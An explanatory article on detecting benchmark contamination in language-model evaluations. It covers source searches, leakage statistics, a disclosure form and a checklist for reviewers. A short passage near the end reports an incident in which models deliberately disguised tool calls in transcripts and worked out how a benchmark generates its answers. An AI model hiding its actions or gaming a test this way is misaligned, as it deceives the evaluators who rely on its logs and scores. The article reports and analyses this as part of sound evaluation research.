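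In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, published in June, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) searched for sources of the questions used in two exams. Medical graduates in Poland must pass the LEK to practise, and doctors take the PES after specialist training. The questions are public, but visitors must get past a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated programs. The researchers wanted to know whether the questions were also available elsewhere.

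They took the autumn 2023 edition of each exam and entered every question, without its answer, into Tavily, a web search service. They then measured how many characters they would have to change to turn the best-matching text into the question, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (entirely different). The median was 0.52 for the LEK and 0.77 for the PES.

For the LEK, the researchers also downloaded the full pages and had GPT-5-mini classify them. It labeled 169 of 194 pages (87%) as containing the same or an equivalent question, but only 36 (19%) as containing the correct answer. Many of the pages without the answer seemed to belong to paid learning portals, which show the question to everyone but the answer only to subscribers. Some of the 36 were on free flashcard sites. For the PES, they found no page with both the question and its answer.

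The contrast between the exams is plausible because every new doctor takes the LEK, which creates a large market for practice material. LEK questions also often recur from one edition to the next. Far fewer people prepare for any one specialist exam.

The study also shows that search previews can miss a lot. Most of the full pages contained the question, even though the median distance of 0.52 suggested a weak match. Part of the difference may come from GPT-5-mini judging equivalence too loosely, which a person could have checked by reading a sample of the pages.

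Lasik and colleagues summarise the result as limited exposure of LEK questions and no exposure of PES questions. "Limited exposure" describes the LEK answers better than the questions, which were nearly all online. The claim of no exposure for PES questions is too strong, because it relies on the top result from a single search service.

The audit measures how exposed the exams are, but not how much that exposure helped any model. It covered all questions, whether or not a model had answered them correctly, and did not check when the pages were published. Comparing each model's accuracy on the 36 questions with its accuracy on the other 158 would have been a useful next step.

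The same study contains a hint that exposure may have had little effect. Lasik and colleagues had models pick the original wording of an exam question from among several altered versions. For Qwen3.5-35B, the estimated share of leaked questions was 8.6% to 9.5% for the 2015 exams and 9.6% to 10.5% for the 2026 exams, which the researchers consider too recent to have leaked. The model therefore showed no sign of recognising old questions better than new ones. However, some of the 2026 questions may have appeared in earlier years, which makes this comparison less reliable.

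### Matching word sequences in MMLU

Automating the searches makes larger samples possible. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (March 2026), Reddy M and Karmakar checked 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 school, university and professional subjects. They took nine questions per subject, searched for the first 150 characters of each, and collected the text previews of the top five results.

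Their program flagged a question as leaked if the previews contained more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences and the exact text of the correct answer. A 27-word question, for example, has 20 such sequences, so at least seven must match. A run of 14 matching words reaches this threshold because it contains seven overlapping sequences.

| Subject area | Questions | Flagged as leaked |
|---|---|---|
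| Science, technology and mathematics | 171 | 18.1% |
| Professional subjects | 126 | 12.7% |
| Social sciences | 99 | 12.1% |
| Humanities | 117 | 10.3% |
| All | 513 | 13.8% |

The correct answer appeared in the previews for 25.3% of the questions, and requiring the question to match as well removed almost half of these. Rates for single subjects mean little. Philosophy had the highest rate, 66.7%, but this was only six of nine questions, with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 93%.

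Reddy M and Karmakar call their rate a lower bound on web exposure, because the program misses paraphrases and the search service covers only part of the web. But the rule can also flag questions wrongly. It pools the five previews, so the question may come from one page and the answer from another. A page that lists all four options contains the text of the correct one even if it doesn't reveal which one that is. Short answers such as "2" or "increases" can appear in unrelated text. Reddy M and Karmakar report no manual check of the 71 flagged questions, although one person could probably have read all the pages in a few days.

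Reddy M and Karmakar estimate the effect of leakage on scores rather than measuring it. They multiply a typical accuracy (0.74) by the flagged share (0.138) and a fixed factor of 0.4, which gives about 4 points. This assumes that leakage raises accuracy on every flagged question by about 30 points. They could have tested the assumption by comparing the models' accuracy on flagged and unflagged questions.

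They also ran a rewording test on 100 other MMLU questions and consider its results consistent with the web search, but the two agree only loosely. Accuracy fell most in law and ethics, by 19.8 points each. It fell by 5 to 14 points in mathematics, biology and computer science, which belong to the area with the most flagged questions.

### Flagging by program and confirming by hand

In *SurveyLens*, Guo, Wen and colleagues (2026) combined an automatic search with a manual check of every result. They asked 11 systems to write literature surveys on 100 topics and compared the output with published surveys written by people. A system that finds the published survey for its topic can follow it, which is search-time leakage. The researchers already knew the title of the document that could leak, which made the automatic search much easier.

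First, a program searched the text and reference list of each generated survey for the published survey's title, ignoring differences in punctuation, capitalization and version numbers. The researchers then read every flagged survey and counted it as a leak only if a substantial part of its content was based on the published survey, so a passing citation did not count.

| Type of system | Surveys | Confirmed leaks | Rate |
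|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language models | 200 | 2 | 1.0% |
| Specialised survey-writing systems | 665 | 46 | 6.9% |
| Deep research agents | 197 | 93 | 47.2% |
| All | 1,062 | 141 | 13.3% |

The rate for deep research agents combines two very different results. Google's agent had leaks in 85.9% of its surveys, and Qwen's had leaks in 8.2%.

Removing the leaked surveys barely changed the agents' average quality rating, which went from 3.43 to 3.40 on a five-point scale. This offers limited reassurance because only 14 of the Google agent's 99 surveys remained, and the figures fit only if those 14 together count as much in the average as the 90 remaining from Qwen. The Google agent's rating fell from 3.71 to 3.66, but its 14 remaining surveys cover just six of the ten disciplines.

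As with transcript reviews, reading only the flagged cases cannot find leaks that the program missed. Guo and colleagues list three kinds of missed leaks: paraphrased text without a citation, text taken from a different survey on the same topic, and reliance on the studies that the published survey cites. They do not report how many flags the readers rejected, or whether anyone read a sample of the unflagged surveys. This information would help other testers decide how far to trust a title search.

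### Near-copies of AIME 2025 problems

A source search has shown that new mathematics problems are not always free of leakage. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tests models on contest problems within hours or days of the event, before any developer could have trained on them. It also relies on the organisers to check that the problems are original.

To see whether this was enough, they used OpenAI's Deep Research to search for earlier versions of the problems from two February 2025 contests. It found similar problems online for eight of the 30 problems in the American AIME and one of the 30 in the HMMT, a university-run tournament. Six of the AIME matches were on the forum Mathematics Stack Exchange, one was on Quora and one was on a tutoring site.

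Some matches are closer than others. The first AIME problem is to find the number bases in which one two-digit number divides another. This reduces to finding when b + 7 divides 9b + 7, which is also the Quora question. A model that had memorised the solution would only have to add up the bases. Problem 17 resembles a forum question about divisibility, but the numbers are different, so the memorised answer would be wrong and only the method would help. On the scale above, the Quora page would get a 4 if it includes a solution, and the forum page would get a 2.

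Balunovic and colleagues conclude that the matches are mostly easier problems and do not affect the overall results. This is convincing for the strongest models but less so for weak ones. GPT-5 scored 95% on the AIME, so it must have scored at least 93% on the 22 problems without a match. A small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 20%, the equivalent of six problems, and could in principle have earned its whole score on the eight problems with near-copies. The paper lists the pages but gives no scores that exclude the affected problems.

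### Erdős problems that were already solved

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom lists on a website that marks each one as open or solved. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, announced on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. According to The Decoder, Weil also reported progress on eleven others and described the problems as open for decades. *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025) notes that Weil has since deleted the post.

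Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation" in a reply quoted in eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems. The website listed these problems as "open" only because Bloom had not seen a solution.

The researchers, Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, confirm this in their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). They list by number the ten problems for which GPT-5 found previously published solutions, and ten more for which it found partial progress in the literature. The literature search was useful because mathematicians had been wasting effort on problems that others had already solved, but its results are not evidence that GPT-5 could prove open conjectures.

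Later projects have separated new solutions from those already in the literature. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, describes a project that went through 700 problems marked as open and classified 13 as addressed. Five appeared to be new solutions the AI had found on its own. The other eight problems already had solutions in the literature. A community register of AI work on the problems now has a separate category, with about 25 entries, for AI solutions where comparable published work was found only afterwards.

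Source checks matter for any benchmark built from open problems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduces one based on Bloom's list, which had 652 unsolved problems out of 1,217 at the time. The "unsolved" label also depends on a search for existing solutions, and that search may have missed some.

The first solution that mathematicians recognised as both autonomous and new was to Erdős problem 728, in January 2026. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that KoishiChan, a forum member who had often found published solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved first, searched for an earlier solution to this one and found none. The paper acknowledges that one could still exist, but KoishiChan's past successes make this failed search better evidence than a stranger's would be.

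### What it means to find nothing

The same reasoning applies to a sample of benchmark items. A clean result is stronger evidence against leakage when the reviewers would have found a larger share of the existing sources.

Every question in the 600-question example comes from a published case report, so the calculation needs a further assumption about which ones leaked. Suppose the 60 leaked items are those for which a free web page gave both the case and the diagnosis before the cutoff, and the other reports published by then were open only to subscribers. Suppose also that reviewers find half of the free pages.

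Of the 273 correct answers, 57 are on leaked items, so reviewers could find a source for about 10% of all correct answers. In a sample of 60, they should find sources for about six. The chance of finding none is roughly 0.1%.

Finding the sources of six out of 60 correct answers would show that some answers were exposed, but not how many. The 95% interval for that proportion is 4% to 20%. Since reviewers find only half of the sources, the leaked share of the correct answers could be anywhere from 8% to 41%, when the true share is 21%.

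Now suppose the reviewers find no source for any of the 60. The upper limit for the share of answers with a findable source, at 95% confidence, is:

1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9%

Dividing by the share of sources that the reviewers find gives an upper limit for the leaked share.

| Share of sources that reviewers find | Upper limit for the leaked share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| All | 5% |
| Half | 10% |
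| A quarter | 19% |
| A tenth | 49% |

In the second row, up to 27 of the 273 correct answers could still come from leaked items. At the accuracies in the example, that leakage could raise the score by up to about 2.6 points. In the last row, a clean sample provides almost no evidence about leakage.

Builders therefore need to measure how often their reviewers find the source page. They can do this by mixing in items whose source pages they already know. If the reviewers find ten of 20 such pages, the best estimate of their detection rate is 50%, but the 95% interval extends down to 27%. Using 27% instead of 50% would raise the upper limit from 10% to 18%.

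The other way to estimate the total number of sources is to have two reviewers search for all 60 items independently. If each finds six sources and three are the same, the first reviewer found half of the second's sources. This suggests that the first reviewer found about half of all the sources, which puts the total at about 12 (6 × 6 / 3). Repeating only a third of the items is enough to check the grading, but it produces too few sources for this estimate.

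Both methods overestimate how well reviewers find sources. A model may have been trained on a source that is behind a paywall, in a printed book or on a deleted page. Developers buy access to some archives, and their older web crawls may still contain deleted pages. Two reviewers using the same search engine will both miss such sources, and a builder is unlikely to include them among the known pages.

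A builder can make the same 60 searches more informative by leaving out answers to items published after the cutoff, because no earlier page can have contained those answers. That leaves 153 correct answers in the example, 57 of them on leaked items. The reviewers should then find about 11 sources instead of six. If they find none, the 10% limit applies to 153 answers, so at most about 15 could be on leaked items instead of 27. This depends on correct publication dates and a correct cutoff, so a few searches on the newer items are still worthwhile.

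## Calculating what the checks could miss and reporting it

What a set of clean results proves depends on which leaks the checks could have found.

| Check | Route | A positive result means | A negative result means | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search turned off, records read | Search-time | The model used an outside source in this run | The records contain no outside source for this run | Unlogged downloads; anything learned in training |
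| Page filters and transcript review | Search-time | The model retrieved a page with the answer | Reviewers saw no such page | Paraphrased answers; pages missing from the records |
| Comparison by publication date | Training | Accuracy is higher on older items, because they leaked or because they are easier | Any gap is probably smaller than the minimum detectable difference | Small leaks; leaks among older items that are also harder |
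| Rewording test | Training | Accuracy depends on the original wording | Exact wording makes no large difference | Answers tied to the facts in the question |
| Repeated runs | Training | The model recites its answers, or is merely confident | The model does not recite its answers | Remembered answers that it explains differently each time |
| Withheld-information test | Training | The model answers without information it should need | The remaining information triggers few memories | Answers that only the missing details bring back |
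| Recitation test | Training | The item was in the training data | These prompts did not draw it out | Items the model remembers but does not recite |
| Source check | Both | The answer was public early enough to leak | Reviewers found no public source in the sample | Sources behind paywalls, deleted or overlooked |

### Why clean results don't simply add up

Eight clean results are weaker evidence than eight independent ones would be, because the checks can miss the same leak. Doctors face the same problem when they repeat a test. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) discusses a stool test that finds 90% of bowel cancers. If a second test missed patients independently of the first, the two together would find 99%. With a correlation of 0.5 between the results, they would find only 94.5%. In the Oxford data that the review analyses,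 the first test missed one of the ten patients with cancer, and the repeat test missed the same patient, so testing twice still found 90%. Ten patients are too few for a precise estimate, but one possible reason is that the test looks for blood, so both tests would miss a tumour that wasn't bleeding.

Similarly, a model may have memorised a benchmark diagnosis from a subscription-only journal. It can still give the right answer when the question is reworded, and it may explain the diagnosis differently each time. It cannot recite the benchmark item if the item's text was not in its training data, and reviewers without a subscription may find no source. All four checks would then miss the same leaked item.

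Suppose 30% of the leaked items are undetectable by any check, and each check finds half of the rest. A single check then finds 35% of all leaked items. Ten checks together can find at most 70%, because they all miss the same 30%, but a calculation that treated them as independent would give 99%.

Adding a check that fails for a different reason is therefore better than repeating a similar one. The date comparison doesn't depend on the wording or on anyone finding the source, so it can detect this kind of leak if the leak is large enough.

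### A limit on every behavioural test

In August 2026, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, proved a limit for any test that looks for training leakage in a model's behaviour. It concerns the test's power, which is the probability that it detects leakage that is really there:

power ≤ τ + ½ × √( (1 + α²ρ²)^m − 1 )

- **m** is the number of items tested.
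- **α** is the share of the benchmark's items that the model saw in training.
- **τ** is the false-alarm rate, the probability of reporting leakage in a clean benchmark.
- **ρ** measures how differently the model behaves on seen and clean items, as far as the test can observe.

If the model behaves identically on both kinds of item, ρ is zero and no test can do better than its false-alarm rate. If the tester records only whether each answer is right or wrong, the definition in the paper reduces to:

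ρ = |p(leaked) − p(clean)| / √( p(clean) × (1 − p(clean)) )

In the 600-question example, with 95% accuracy on leaked items and 40% on clean ones, ρ is 0.55/0.49, or about 1.12.

If 5% of 100 items leaked, ρ = 1 and the false-alarm rate is 5%, then α²ρ² is 0.0025, and 1.0025 to the power of 100 is about 1.284. Subtracting 1 leaves 0.284, half the square root of that is 0.27, and adding the false-alarm rate gives 0.32. This is the highest possible chance of detecting the leak, so any test will miss it at least 68% of the time.

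The 32% is only an upper bound, and the true figure is lower. The paper's approximation for the best possible test gives about 13% in this case.

Quadrupling the number of items to 400 raises the ceiling from 32% to 70%. Doubling ρ to 2 or doubling the size of the leak has the same effect. A more revealing test can therefore greatly reduce the number of questions needed. In the earlier recitation example, the model reproduced one in ten leaked items but one in 10,000 clean ones, which makes ρ about 10. With 100 items and a 5% leak, that test would catch at least one recited item about 40% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of about 1%.

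The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- All seen items follow one pattern of behaviour and all clean items another.
- The tester draws the items independently. Fifty answers to the same question count as one item, and so do several paraphrases of it.
- Training on some items does not change how the model behaves on the rest. The MuSR experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues, in which accuracy rose just as much on the other items, shows that this can fail.
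- Nothing the model does on seen items is impossible on clean ones. If it were, a single such response would settle the matter.

The formula also gives each item a 5% chance of having leaked. If exactly five of the 100 items leaked, a companion result in the paper gives almost the same ceiling, 31%. The limit does not apply to searches of the training data.

### What a real test can detect

Most tests give each item a score, such as right or wrong, and compare averages. Shihab and colleagues call the strength of such a score its efficacy. This is the difference between its average on seen and clean items, divided by its standard deviation on clean items. Efficacy can never exceed ρ. The smallest leaked share that the test would detect 80% of the time is roughly:

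2.486 / (efficacy × √m)

The constant is smaller than the 2.8 in the minimum detectable difference because this test checks for a change in only one direction. The formula assumes that the tester already knows how the model scores on clean items.

| Efficacy | 100 items | 500 items | 1,000 items | 5,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Not detectable | Not detectable | 79% | 35% |
| 0.25 | 99.5% | 45% | 32% | 14% |
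| 0.50 | 50% | 22% | 16% | 7% |
| 1.00 | 25% | 11% | 8% | 3.5% |

"Not detectable" means the test would have less than 80% power even if every item had leaked. This can easily happen with a rewording test. In the small models that Opoku and Banahene trained on leaked mathematics items, the average gap between the original and the new wording was only 6 points. With 200 items and a standard error of 3.5 points, a one-sided test would detect a completely leaked benchmark only about half the time.

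Even these figures are optimistic. Shihab and colleagues used the formula to choose the number of items for nine combinations of small open models and datasets that had passed their validity checks. Power should have been 80%, but it was between 1% and 74%. Simulating the actual test on control data worked better, giving a usable number of items in eight of the nine cases, with power between 79% and 92%. It gave no recommendation for the ninth.

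Each method needs control items that the model has certainly seen and control items that it has certainly not seen. Outsiders usually have neither for a closed model, so they cannot calculate the test's efficacy without further assumptions. At best, they can state how large a leak the test could have detected if its efficacy were, say, 0.5 or 1.

The two sets of controls must also be alike. In six of their earlier experiments, Shihab and colleagues took the two sets from different collections of text, and a program could tell them apart almost perfectly without using the model. A leakage test would have picked up the same difference. *Excess Separability* (2026) recommends that builders release a matched twin with each new benchmark, made by randomly dividing items from the same source. Later testers would then have a comparison set without having to write one and show that it is similar.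 The twin helps only as long as it stays out of training data.

In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) show how much these problems matter in practice. They tested three statistical methods on 25 models, most of which had known training data, and only 201 of 335 results (60%) were correct. In one part of the study, the methods had to distinguish training data from held-out data in samples of 2,000 documents.

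| Method | What it compares | Correct results |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | The suspect texts with similar texts the model has not seen | 28 of 32 |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | The suspect texts with imitations written by another model | 12 of 32 |
| CoDeC | The model's confidence with and without another example from the dataset | 16 of 32 |

CoDeC flagged everything, so it got half of them right. Dataset Inference did well here because it had a suitable comparison set, but it raised false alarms when the two sets differed in style or content. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that openness about training data is the most reliable basis for a claim that a benchmark is clean, and that statistical tests can only supplement that openness.

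### A disclosure form with room for "unknown"

Angulo and colleagues propose attaching a form with four fields to every published score:

1. **Strata:** the scores for subgroups of items, each with its size and an interval.
2. **Elicitation budget:** how the tester got the answers out of the model, including the test software and its version, the budget, the number of attempts and the way of combining them.
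3. **Contamination controls:** an entry for each of the five types of leakage, which can be "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable".
4. **Regeneration:** whether the builder has published a procedure for producing new items.

An "unknown" entry should include one of three reasons: "unverifiable" if the reporter cannot find out, "not assessed" if nobody checked, or "withheld" if the reporter knows but won't say. These reasons make the form easier to fill in honestly and distinguish facts that only the developer has from work that the tester skipped.

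Suppose a builder tests another model on 600 private questions of the same design as before. It answers 130 of the 300 older questions correctly and 120 of the 300 newer ones. The form might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Strata | Before the cutoff: 43% of 300 (interval 38–49%). After it: 40% of 300 (34–46%) |
| Elicitation budget | Exact model version and script version; one attempt; no tools; answer limit stated |
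| Direct leakage | Controlled: nobody outside the team had the items before this run |
| Derivative leakage | Not controlled for the 300 older questions, whose source reports predate the cutoff |
| Temporal leakage | Not applicable: no question asks for a later outcome |
| Distributional leakage | Unknown, not assessed: the builder tested no altered versions |
| Acquired leakage | Not applicable: the model had no tools or other outside source |
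| Regeneration | The builder has published the instructions for writing questions, but not the questions |

The form relies on the reporter's honesty, and it is easy to enter "controlled" without enough evidence. For example, Angulo and colleagues' own sample record marks acquired leakage as "controlled" because the network was off and people had reviewed the transcripts, but nobody had monitored the boundary of the test environment. The form's rules require "unknown" in this case, and the accompanying software flags the entry.

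### What published documents disclose

To see what developers and researchers already report, Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders read 41 documents: 12 system cards, 20 benchmark papers and nine third-party evaluation reports. The coders looked only at the first capability score in each document's main text and marked each of the form's eight entries as fully reported, mentioned, left out or not applicable. An author then settled the disagreements, and 38 documents remained in the final count.

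Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect agreement.

| Entry | Same code from both coders | Kappa | Fully reported | At least mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strata | 45% | 0.18 | 39% | 58% |
| Elicitation budget | 48% | 0.10 | 13% | 92% |
| Direct leakage | 69% | 0.33 | 5% | 21% |
| Derivative leakage | 79% | 0.00 | 0% | 11% |
| Temporal leakage | 83% | 0.31 | 8% | 16% |
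| Distributional leakage | 79% | 0.00 | 8% | 11% |
| Acquired leakage | 55% | 0.24 | 5% | 38% |
| Regeneration | 59% | 0.35 | 11% | 50% |

No document covered all five types of leakage. The system cards did not fully report any of the eight entries for the score in question, although a card that covers dozens of tests has little room for each one.

The low kappas have two causes. For derivative and distributional leakage, both coders nearly always recorded that the document contained nothing, so they would agree often by chance alone, which lowers kappa. For strata and acquired leakage, the low kappas reflect real disagreement. In ten of the last 18 disagreements about acquired leakage, the coders differed on whether the entry applied at all. When one coder repeated five documents, the kappa with that coder's own earlier answers was 0.84, so carelessness is not the main explanation.

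The disclosure rates are therefore rough. Depending on how one settles the disputed cases, the rate could be from 0% to 45% for acquired leakage and from 14% to 51% for strata. However they are settled, no document fully reported derivative leakage. Derivative leakage matters most for a benchmark made from published case reports. The audit did not test whether builders can fill in the form correctly or whether readers understand it.

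### Why each run needs its own certificate

The same 600 questions may have no search-time leakage in a closed-book run but a lot when a research agent answers them a week later. Angulo and colleagues therefore want whoever publishes a score to certify that particular run for this type of leakage.

They regard the other four types as stable once the benchmark is released, but this is true only for a given model, because each new model has new training data.

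Saved transcripts may not be enough evidence when agents have code tools. After the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research estimated that over 7% of the transcripts they examined contained tool calls that the models had deliberately disguised. Logs from outside the test environment are harder for a model to alter. Many of the models had also worked out how the benchmark generates its answers, which OpenAI says is possible from its published code, so a network barrier would not have prevented it.

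### Rewriting an overclaim

The builder who measured 43% accuracy on the older questions and 40% on the newer ones found no leakage, but this does not show that the benchmark is clean. The 3-point gap has a 95% interval from about −5 to 11 points, so it is compatible both with no leakage and with the 11-point gap that leakage caused in the original example. An 11-point gain on half the questions would add between 5 and 6 points to the total score.

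The builder also had reviewers search for the sources of 60 correct answers. They found none, but in a trial they had found only ten of 20 known source pages. A statement that fits this evidence would be:

> In a closed-book run on the stated date, the model answered 250 of 600 questions correctly (41.7%). The request offered no tools, and the saved responses contain no searches. Accuracy was 3 points higher on questions from before the training cutoff than on later ones (95% interval −5 to 11). If the two groups are equally difficult, leakage may have added up to about 6 points to the total score. With this many questions, the comparison would miss a true gap of 11 points about one time in five. Reviewers looked for published sources for 60 sampled correct answers and found none, but their searches found only half of a set of known sources and could not cover subscription-only journals.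 These results apply only to this model and run.

The builder should also report the 40% score on the newer questions (interval 34–46%) next to the total, because that score depends least on what the model may have memorised.

Other overclaims need similar treatment.

| Overclaim | Bounded version |
|---|---|
| "The model had no access to the web." | "The request listed no search tool, and none of the 600 responses contains a search." |
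| "The model has not memorised the questions." | "Rewording changed accuracy by 1 point (interval −4 to 6). This test cannot detect answers tied to the facts in a question." |
| "The benchmark was not in the training data." | "The prompts drew out none of the 300 items, but did draw out 14 of 20 texts that the model is known to have memorised." |
| "We removed all contaminated answers." | "Reviewers confirmed nine of 12 flagged leaks and found none in 100 randomly chosen unflagged transcripts, so up to about 3% of the unflagged ones could still contain a leak." |

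### A checklist for reviewers

A paper that looks harder for leakage will usually find more of it. Medicine has the same problem with side effects. According to Loke, Price and Herxheimer (2007), in *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, studies that look for them actively report substantially more than studies that wait for patients to mention them. A reviewer who favours the paper with the fewest reported leaks may therefore be rewarding the weakest search. These questions are a better guide:

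1. Does the paper state what ability the score measures and what material the model was allowed to use?
2. Does it give the date of the run, the exact model version, the tools and the number of attempts?
3. Does the evidence that search was off come from saved requests and responses, or only from a setting or an instruction?
4. If the model could search, how many answers did the reviewers flag and confirm, and how did they re-grade them? Did anyone read a sample of the unflagged transcripts?
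5. Does the paper date each item by the first appearance of its source, and compare that date with each model's training data cutoff?
6. Does every "no significant difference" come with an interval and the smallest difference the test could have detected?
7. Did the authors use clean control items of the same kind and difficulty?
8. Did they try the check on a known leak to see whether it would have found one?
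9. Did they fix the thresholds before they saw the results?
10. Do the checks have different weaknesses, or would the same memorised answer pass all of them?
11. For a source check, how many correct answers did the reviewers search for, and what share of known sources did they find?
12. Does the paper list the types of leakage that nobody tested for?
13. Would the main result survive the largest leak that the checks could have missed? If one model leads another by 3 points and undetected leakage could have added 6 points to its score, the ranking is not established.
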